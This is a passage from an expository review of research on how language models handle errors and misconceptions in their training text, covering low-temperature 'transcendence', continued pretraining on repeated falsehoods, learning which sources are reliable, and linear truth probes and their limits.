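A model can outperform the people whose text it learned from without any preference for truth, if their errors are scattered. The best-known demonstration is *Transcendence*, a chess study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024). The result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours probable answers. At temperature 1, the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, while near 0 it almost always picks the most probable one.

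Zhang and colleagues first proved that a perfect imitator gains nothing at temperature 1. If $k$ experts contribute equally to the data on every question, the model learns the average of their answers, and its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

An average of the experts can't outperform the best one. But as the temperature approaches 0, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest average probability, or is shared equally if there is a tie. This works like a vote in which each expert can divide one vote among several answers, and the answer with the most votes wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best expert at low enough temperatures if and only if choosing the winner of this vote would.

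They tested this with 50-million-parameter models trained on games from the website Lichess. The training text gave only the moves and result of each game, without the board or the rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not surpass the players in its data.

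Most of the gain came from a few positions. In the first model's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern would arise if weak players usually chose reasonable moves but occasionally made blunders that others would avoid.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out. Moves did vary less in the data with higher rating limits. But this comparison covered only three datasets, and only positions common enough to have at least a hundred recorded moves, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

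The type of error writers make can determine whether a model that copies them is right at low temperature. Suppose every writer answers a question correctly 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer appears 10% of the time. If all their mistakes are the same wrong answer, it appears 70% of the time. At temperature 1, the model is right 30% of the time in both cases. At a temperature near 0, it is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

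This is the same arithmetic that made pairs misleading in Krestnikov's first version. Dividing the errors among many answers helps the correct one win, whether or not the model treats it differently. A model that stores only a blend can therefore give better answers than most of its sources. For a shared misconception, the same procedure removes whatever chance the expert answer had. (Voting between finished models has a similar weakness when their errors are correlated.)

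### Experts who write more

The example assumes that everyone writes equally often about the question. But experts usually write more about their own subject, which can make a view held by few people common in text. Suppose 10 experts all give the right answer and 90 other people all give the same wrong one. The right answer becomes more common in text once each expert writes more than nine times as much about the question as each of the others.

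Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested both situations with an invented world of people, places and other entities. They simulated writers who each knew some of the facts and had the rest wrong, then trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on their output. With 100 writers who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single writer's.

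In a second experiment, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more about the topics they knew. Accuracy rose as writers kept more closely to those topics, and it became almost perfect with enough writers. Abreu and colleagues present this as the solution for shared misconceptions, and their theory supports it: whoever is more likely to be right about a question must also be more likely to write about it. But they appear to have drawn each writer's wrong facts at random, so the experiment did not test a single false answer shared by many writers. It also did not require the model to identify experts. The right answers simply became more common in the text. A model that only copies frequencies would benefit too, and would still fail wherever laypeople write most of the text. (Labelling the sources might help in that case.)

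A third experiment bears more directly on whether a model can assess claims on evidence. Abreu and colleagues asked a model with 1 billion parameters questions that required combining two facts that no single writer knew. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on which answers are common. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. The model could therefore reach some conclusions that nobody had written. However, none of the writers wrote anything false, so it is unknown whether the model would still reach such a conclusion if many writers directly stated the opposite.

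### Repeating falsehoods to a trained model

The experiments described so far train models from scratch. Others start with a model that already gives the right answers and continue its pretraining on text that contradicts them. Developers use continued pretraining to update models with new text, so a model could learn repeated falsehoods this way.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text consisting entirely of statements about 52 well-established facts. They gave each fact a plausible false alternative, such as hockey players hitting a ball instead of a puck. The statements were written in the style of encyclopedias, news, forums, academic papers and social media. The errors were coherent, meaning that every false statement about a given fact gave the same wrong answer.

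When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55%. Typically, 25% to 35% of replies matched neither answer throughout. With an equal mix, the correct answer was therefore about as common as the false one or somewhat more common, even though the models had learned the correct answers long before. A model often kept one answer for a long stretch of training and then switched within a few checkpoints.

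Churina and colleagues also examined the activations with the "logit lens", which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if that layer were the last. The false answers became more probable than the correct ones mainly in the last layers. For example, one model ranked "cheetah" above "tiger" as the fastest animal until layer 26, then reversed the order. Other answers changed as early as layer 9.

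They interpret their results to mean that misinformation replaces the model's internal representation of a fact. The cheetah example suggests that, for at least some facts, the correct answer is instead still present partway through the model and later layers override it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the logit lens can be unreliable in middle layers.

In another test, they replaced activations in the altered model with those from a model without the false training, which restored up to 56.8% of the correct answers. This helps to locate the change, but it can't show that the altered model had kept the correct answers, because the replacement activations came from a model that could still answer correctly.

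The training damaged the models in other ways. After about 1,000 steps, they tended to produce loops and fragments when asked to justify their false answers, and their scores on a common-sense test fell sharply. TruthfulQA scores mostly stayed stable, so the benchmark would not have revealed the new errors.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, provide stronger evidence that a model can retain a true answer. They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the true statements instead. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements favoured the false capital over the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

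Tian and Rizoiu then tested the same models with a guessing game that never appeared in training. The game uses eight cities. For each country, the model answers seven questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best matches its answers. The false training raised the rate of picking the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for example, favoured the false capital 99.6% of the time when asked directly, but its answers in the game led to the true capital 96.1% of the time.

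The model had evidently kept the true answer and could still use it when the question took a different form. Asking indirectly can therefore recover an answer that the model doesn't give when asked directly. But most of the original training text presumably gave that answer, so the model kept an earlier majority answer despite later repetition of a different one. An expert view that was always rare in the text might not survive.

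The game also has limitations as a way to find hidden knowledge. Its rule corrects for any single wrong reply, so it hides small shifts in the model's answers. Not every model did as well as Qwen3.5. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 88.1% for its control, and in most of the additional errors it named a city that was neither the true nor the false capital. Some smaller models also answered the direct question about a fact correctly but still moved towards the false capital in the game.

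Tian and Rizoiu found a similar split with a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. They often repeated the story of the arrests even after they had stopped giving the false number.

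## Learning which sources to trust

Krestnikov's training text gave no sign of who had written each solution, so the model couldn't use the source to tell a consistent falsehood from the truth. Ordinary text usually has clues to its source, such as a name, a web address or a writing style. A model might learn from these clues that textbooks tend to be right about the brain and films don't, and then prefer the textbook account of amnesia even if the film version appears more often.

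Joshi and colleagues proposed the persona hypothesis to explain how this could happen. Under this hypothesis, authors who tend to be right share recognisable features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these authors together and represent them as a single truthful persona, even if none of them is right about everything. It can then continue text in keeping with that persona, even on subjects that few of them have written about.

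### The persona hypothesis

If a model infers a persona from what it reads, its activations might show, before it answers, whether the answer will be truthful. Joshi and colleagues gave the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained probes on the activations it produced while reading each question. The best probe predicted with about 70% accuracy whether the answer would be truthful. That is a modest improvement over always predicting an untruthful answer, which would be right about 61% of the time because Alpaca answered only 39% of a test sample truthfully.

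The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it did not rely on topic alone. But it may not have detected anything about authors. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it picked up style or false assumptions in the questions, and a model could recognise a loaded question without grouping truthful authors together.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca, or trained it further on a small dataset. One version learned the true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, another learned false answers, and a third learned ordinary trivia as a control. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers to the remaining TruthfulQA questions and to 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark.

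| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The questions are mostly unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality should not help a model answer questions about the climate. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training switched Alpaca to a persona it already had. Training on 20% of the data worked as well as training on 80%, which fits this explanation.

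However, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may simply have learned to deny whatever a question assumes. The last column is a better test because its questions come from outside TruthfulQA. Training on true answers added only 5 percentage points there, well within the margin of error of about 10. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect.

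The most direct evidence comes from the arithmetic experiment, in which Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on equations by seven labelled authors. Each of the four operators had a true and a false meaning, and three of the authors used all four. In one version, two of these three were usually right about every operator and the third was usually wrong. In the other, each was right about only two operators, with little overlap.

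The remaining four authors never used the fourth operator in training, and the test was how the model would complete their equations with it. When the training text included consistently truthful authors, the model gave the true answer for an author who had been right about the other three operators and the false answer for one who had been wrong about them. Without consistently truthful authors, it tended to give the false answer even for the one of the four with the best record, because the most similar author who had used the fourth operator in training was wrong about it.

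A model can extend an author's reliability to a new subject, but only if authors in its training text who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, and nothing in the equations marked the choice. The model learned that some authors resemble each other, and it would extend the beliefs of a consistent group of conspiracy theorists to new subjects in the same way.

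### How a model can learn reliability without being told

A model can favour truthful authors only if something in the training text distinguishes them from others. Their claims may, for example, fit better with other documents. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on two invented news outlets' descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. The outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, both described every chatbot but disagreed about what each one did.

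For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no source attached. When Berglund and colleagues set the reliability of TechNews at 90%, these descriptions matched TechNews for 90% of these 40 chatbots and BusinessNews for the other 10%. For the remaining 20 chatbots, the training data contained only the two conflicting reports, and the researchers tested which one the model would repeat.

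The model gave the TechNews answer 98% of the time when TechNews was 100% reliable, 100% of the time at 90% reliability, and 92% of the time at 75%. At 50%, where neither outlet was more reliable, it gave the TechNews answer 60% of the time. That may be chance, or the model may have started with a slight bias toward a technology outlet on chatbots. The test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues also required it to act as the chatbot, their early results were inconclusive.

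Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the outlets with tags made of random characters, which have no reputation at all. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. The model could learn which tag was reliable as follows:

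1. One document defines an alias, for example "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is the alias.
2. Other documents contain questions and answers about xyz, such as that xyz was a queen. A model that has absorbed the definition finds these answers easier to predict, so its loss falls.
3. Definitions with a different tag are always wrong. One might say that "abc" is Socrates, while the questions and answers about abc describe someone who lived in Britain. Absorbing this definition makes the answers harder to predict.
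4. Over thousands of documents, training therefore favours weights that make more use of definitions with the reliable tag.

In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the same model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the difference came from the first stage, which had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag.

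Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the direction of training updates. Each update shifts the model's weights to make some piece of text more probable. After the first stage, the shift from a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the shift from the matching answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The researchers measured this alignment but could not establish its cause.

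The model does not seem to have stored where it learned each definition. While it answered questions about an alias, probes could not identify from its activations which tag had come with the definition, except when the alias came before the tag in the definition. A model might therefore learn more from a reliable source than from an unreliable one without later representing their claims separately.

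It is also unclear whether the model learned to favour one tag or to discount the other. When asked directly who an alias was, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, but the model did do better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages.

### When the reliable source is outnumbered

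Neither study made the reliable source rarer than the unreliable one. In one, both outlets described every chatbot, and in the other, the two tags covered equal numbers of people in the first stage. In the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the model had seen three authors use every operator, and two of them were truthful.

In both fine-tuning studies, "reliable" also meant agreeing with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included five questions about each person as separate training documents. These documents agreed with the person's definition if it was tagged reliable and conflicted with it if it was tagged unreliable. If the documents had repeated a popular mistake, a source that made the same mistake would have looked reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models in this way.

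A model could learn to trust experts even from questions that most people get right. Suppose most text is correct on 20 questions, and textbooks agree with it on 19 of them while forum posts agree on 14. The model could learn that textbooks are more reliable, and then follow them on amnesia, where most text is wrong.

A small change to the chatbot experiment would test this. For the 20 chatbots with no unattributed descriptions, BusinessNews reports could outnumber TechNews reports nine to one. A model that only copied frequencies would repeat BusinessNews, while one that gave enough weight to reliability would still repeat TechNews.

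Repeated reports should sometimes outweigh a reliable source, but only if they are independent. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. A report from a source that is right with probability $r$ multiplies the odds of its answer by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A report from a source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19, while a report from a source that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Seven independent reports from the weaker sources multiply the odds by about 17, so it takes eight, which multiply them by about 26, to outweigh one report from the better source. But if all eight copied the same report, together they should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

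Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, came closer to testing this, although they put the sources in the prompt rather than the training data. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven preferred claims from government agencies and newspapers to claims from private individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, even though repetition alone adds no evidence.

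Schuster and colleagues then developed a fine-tuning method that reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. So models can learn to give more weight to a credible source than to a repeated one, at least for documents in a prompt. Because the facts were invented, the experiment could not show whether the preferred source was more often right.

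### Recognising a better source and acting on it

Real web pages give models much more information than a source's name. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each of five models one paragraph for each side and recorded which paragraph its answer agreed with.

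In tests by Wan and colleagues, relevance to the question had the most effect on how convincing a text was to the models. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or making its tone more objective made it no more convincing, and sometimes less. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing. This could favour popular claims, since a page that repeats a myth may address the question more directly than a clinical review. But the tests left out the web addresses, so the result does not concern the reputations of sources.

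Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, did include addresses. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In another, the model had only an unreliable document, and the correct response was to decline to answer. They prompted the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates for some of the pairings.

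| Model | Britannica against Reddit | Britannica against fan fiction | Fan fiction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | 33.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 24.3% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 6.7% | 71.3% |
| o3 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 99.8% |

All four models were wrong less than half the time, which is better than picking one of the two conflicting figures at random, so they made some use of the source. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason in writing before they answer, did much better than the other two. The last column suggests that the models favoured the better source when they had a choice but rarely rejected a bad one. The test used only one document on each side, so it does not show what happens when most documents are unreliable. Newer models have since replaced all four.

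All the models Ahdritz and Kleiman tested could identify the better sources when asked separately, but they did not always act on that distinction. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified fan fiction as a non-factual source, but then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the gap between how models rate news outlets and how much they rely on them. The models' ratings of the outlets had a correlation of 0.41 with the reference ratings. How much the models changed their beliefs after being shown an outlet's claim had a correlation of only 0.089 with the outlet's reference rating, and 0.46 with the models' own rating. The models therefore misjudged some outlets and only partly used their own judgements. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better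 at taking the source into account.

### Accuracy or reputation

A model that prefers an encyclopaedia to fan fiction may be responding to the encyclopaedia's accuracy, its formal style, its prestige or how often its name appears in text. These traits usually occur together. The exceptions, such as a correct but obscure specialist or a famous newspaper that repeats a popular mistake, matter most for expert minority views.

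There is good evidence that reputation and style affect models. All 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that models must learn to tell sources apart mainly by style, because developers usually train them on documents without source labels. When they used real news articles, with a similar style on both sides, GPT-4o's error rate rose from an average of 20.3% to 28.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 9.3% to 24.0%. The real articles may have been harder for other reasons too.

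Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, found that changing a statement's vocabulary can change how credible language models find its speaker. Guan gave six models meaningless New Age statements and attributed them to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People had rated the physicist's version 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale, but the models tended to favour the spiritual leader. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the models mostly favoured the physicist. Neither speaker's accuracy had changed, so the models were probably judging how well the words suited the speaker, though Guan used only two statements of each kind.

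Other results suggest that models' judgements do track accuracy to some extent. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models screenshots of six neutral news articles, changing only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" Of the total probability Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to "yes" and "no", about 99.8% went to "yes" for the New York Times and about 1% for the National Enquirer.

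The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. With so few outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The ratings may also overlap with general reputation, so a model that knew only the outlets' reputations could produce a similar order. Its ranking also had at least one clear mistake, placing the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, which the website rates higher.

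Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. They interpret this as deference to the outlet over the evidence. But the question was about the news source, so it was reasonable for the outlet's name to have a large effect. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended almost entirely on the text rather than the name.

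Liao and Cao also located this judgement inside the model. When they copied activations from one screenshot to another, the credibility judgement began to transfer at around layers 19 to 21 of 28. Shifting the activations at layer 20 along a direction associated with credibility reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 41% and the effect of the sourcing by 25%. The model therefore uses this credibility information in its answers. The shift also affected seven outlets that they had not used to find the direction. However, it weakens the influence of all outlets together, so it can't correct one outlet's undeserved reputation.

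A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence worked better, reducing the effect of the name by 89%. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that simple prompts often fail to override language models' preferences for particular sources, and that these preferences can completely outweigh the content.

The clearest evidence that models can learn about accuracy itself comes from experiments that used random tags. The tags had no style or prestige, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from how well they had predicted other text. But a usually reliable tag can still mislead a model. In another version of the experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags imperfect guides to whether a definition was correct. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more than correct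 definitions with the usually unreliable tag, even though other training documents contradicted the wrong definitions.

Guan also tested whether models use a record of accuracy given in the prompt. Two people in a fictional village had forecast the river level for 20 weeks, and one had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models gave the better forecaster's new forecasts more credence, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five of them also gave that person's word 18 to 30 points more credence on natural causes of local events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but at most 6 points more on spiritual causes.

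The forecasting record had less effect when the better forecaster attributed the forecasts to a river spirit rather than a measuring post, although the forecasts were equally accurate. This may not be a bias, since someone who consults spirits may be a worse judge of what causes fevers. It is harder to justify the models giving the record any weight on the causes of disease, because being right about river levels is weak evidence of medical knowledge. A model that extends trust this widely could treat a specialist in one subject as an authority on another.

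## Truth probes and the difference between true, likely and widely believed

Besides trusting good sources, a model might favour better answers by tracking whether a statement is true, whoever makes it. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by training probes on statements labelled true or false, and much of the later work builds on *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark (2023).

### Finding a truth direction

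Marks and Tegmark studied the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta. They used fixed templates to generate thousands of true and false statements about the locations of cities ("The city of Denver is in Vietnam"), the sizes of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and the English translations of Spanish words. They also added "not" to the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". They kept the statements simple so that if a probe failed, the cause was unlikely to be the model not knowing the answer.

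To find where a model might store its judgement of whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark asked Llama-2-13B to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacements at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". By that point the model has processed the whole statement but not the request for a label, so they trained their probes on activations from there.

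Their probe needs only two averages. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones, the truth direction $\theta$ and the probe's output for a new statement with activations $x$ are

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^{\top}x}}$$

The probe classifies the statement as true if $p(x)$ is above 0.5. In an example with two activations instead of thousands, the averages might be (2, 1) for true statements and (−2, −1) for false ones. The direction is then (4, 2). A new statement with activations (1, −1) gives 4 − 2 = 2, and the probe's output is 0.88.

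The usual alternative is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark point out that these weights may tilt away from the truth direction to cancel out an unrelated feature that overlaps with it. The probe can still be accurate, but its direction is then a worse estimate of the one the model uses.

Probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the translation statements correctly in the two larger models, so they had learned something that applies beyond numbers. The smaller models were less consistent. In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements separated in one direction when they used "larger" and in the opposite direction when they used "smaller", while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

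Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses this direction. They added it to the model's activations on false translation statements, subtracted it from those on true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from ordinary and negated city statements scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two probes were about equally accurate. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects the model's answers.

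### Ruling out text likelihood

Language models usually give true sentences a higher probability than false ones, so a probe could score well by detecting that probability instead of truth. The correlation between truth and the log probability from Llama-2-70B was 0.85 for the ordinary city statements and 0.95 for the translations.

Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated translations. A probe that detected only likelihood would get most of these statements wrong, but Marks and Tegmark's probes generally did well on them in the larger models once the training data included some negated statements.

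They also trained a probe on likelihood alone, using 10,000 passages that made no factual claims. Each passage ended in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. The probe was accurate on the ordinary translations, but worse than chance on some sets where likelihood and truth conflict. The model's activations must therefore contain information about truth beyond how probable a sentence is.

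The interventions give a less clear result. In Llama-2-13B, a difference-in-means direction from the likelihood passages scored 0.70 for turning false into true and 0.54 for the reverse, not far below the scores of some truth directions. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this, but they suggest it may be because they tested the interventions on ordinary translations, where likely and true almost always coincide.

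The likelihood of a text also differs from the number of documents that make its claim. Hardly any document asserts that Paris is not in France, even though the model assigns those words a fairly high probability. A model could label that sentence correctly by using the fact that nearly all text puts Paris in France and then accounting for the word "not". The negated statements therefore rule out that a probe is tracking sentence probability, but it could still be tracking what most of the relevant text asserts.

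### Popularity is harder to rule out

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because their statements were simple and uncontroversial, they "cannot disambiguate truth from closely related features, such as 'commonly believed' or 'verifiable'". In an appendix, they add that they did not separate truth from what educated people believe. Experts and the public both believe that Denver is not in Vietnam, for example, and the evidence supports them.

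For one of their test sets, Marks and Tegmark used claims that GPT-3 had written and people had labelled, and kept only those on which the labellers agreed. A misconception that all the labellers shared would therefore have been labelled as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this problem is hard to avoid. To train a probe, researchers need statements they can label with confidence, which excludes most disputed claims. In the rest, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being "true and commonly believed" or being accepted by the scientific community. If some labels are wrong, a probe that detects popular belief can even outscore one that detects truth. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a widely used set of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly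 true.

A small calculation shows how much a high score can hide. Suppose a test has 1,000 statements, and the popular answer is right for 900 of them. One probe reads only popularity, and another reads truth but makes random errors on 10% of statements:

| What the probe reads | Score where popularity and truth agree (900) | Score where they conflict (100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity only | 100% | 0% | 90% |
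| Truth, with random errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On statements like those about cities, a probe for what is widely believed would score close to 100%, about the same as a probe for truth, because popular belief and truth agree almost every time.

Researchers could test whether a probe tracks truth or popularity by training it on statements where the two agree and testing it on statements where they conflict. They would first need to measure popularity, by surveying the public or counting how often each answer appears in an open training corpus. These measures may differ, so a thorough test would include conflicts between truth and each measure.

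The test set should contain both surprising truths and popular misconceptions, so that a probe can't succeed by giving every statement the same label. If the probe scored well above 50% on both kinds of statement, it would be tracking something other than popularity. If it scored well below 50% on both, it would be tracking mainly popularity. A score near 50% could mean that the probe tracked a mixture, or that the model hadn't learned the facts. To check whether the model had learned them, researchers could train another probe on some of these statements and test it on the rest.

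Marks and Tegmark ran a similar test for likelihood. In ordinary city statements, likelihood and truth agree, and probes trained only on these did worse on negated translations than probes also trained on negated city statements. Training on examples where two properties agree can therefore produce a probe that partly tracks the wrong one, and the same could easily happen with popularity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a direction separating what people of a past era believed from what they rejected was almost at right angles to the truth direction.

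Even if a probe succeeded on the conflicting statements, this would not show whether it tracks truth or expert opinion. Separating the two would require testing claims that most experts once got wrong, such as claims about the accuracy of flashbulb memories, on a model trained only on text from before the correction. A model trained on later text could have learned the corrected view from it.

### Probes trained on misconceptions

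TruthfulQA seems to offer a way around the problem, because its questions are about popular mistakes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, turned it into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They gave the pairs to LLaMA-7B and trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another. Many of the probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs held back from training. Labelling every pair false would be about 56% accurate, because each question has on average 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones.

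They then used the probes to change the model's answers. They picked the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output $h$ of each one every time the model produced a token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $s$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The shift raised Alpaca's truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger shift makes the model more truthful but less helpful.

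Li and colleagues also report that their probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's own answers. They take this as evidence that the model contains information it does not express. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a probe guessing between "true" and "false" is right about half the time, while a model writing an answer has no such advantage.

These probes do not simply treat popular answers as true, because they would then do badly on TruthfulQA. But a probe trained on labelled misconceptions could learn to reject whatever is popular, which would score 90% if the popular answer is wrong on 90% of the questions. Levinstein and Herrmann describe someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what he believes. A probe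 could likewise reverse a model's record of popular opinion and be accurate without detecting what the model believes.

The probes may also have used simpler cues. True answers in TruthfulQA contain more negations than false ones, and Namjoo and colleagues showed that negations can mislead a truth probe. Li and colleagues also appear to have split the pairs at random, not by question, so answers to the same question, some of them paraphrases, would have been in both the training and the test data.

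Inference-time intervention also improved scores on three other benchmarks, though by less. If the shift only made the model reject popular answers, those scores should have fallen, because popular answers are right on most ordinary questions. The intervention therefore probably uses a signal broader than unpopularity, but these results don't settle whether that signal is truth. A better training set would mix ordinary facts and misconceptions in proportions such that an answer's popularity doesn't predict whether it is true.

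### The dispute over negation

Levinstein and Herrmann also had experimental evidence against truth probes. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network trained on statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, and applied it to a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Depending on the layer, the probe classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the same kind of statement with "not" added. Training it on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised its accuracy on negated facts to just 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probe had probably found a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training data.

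Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures to generalize to the models instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes succeeded on negated statements for none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. An AUROC above 0.5 is a low bar, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

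Bao and colleagues also checked whether a probe can create a truth signal where the model has none. On statements about animals, probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights and 1.0 when it had its trained weights, so the signal must come from what the model learned.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a probe on negated statements in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. It separated true from false as accurately as on the original statements, so they attributed the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to the model's representations. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model may represent the truth of both kinds of statement along different directions, so that a probe fitted to one kind fails on the other.

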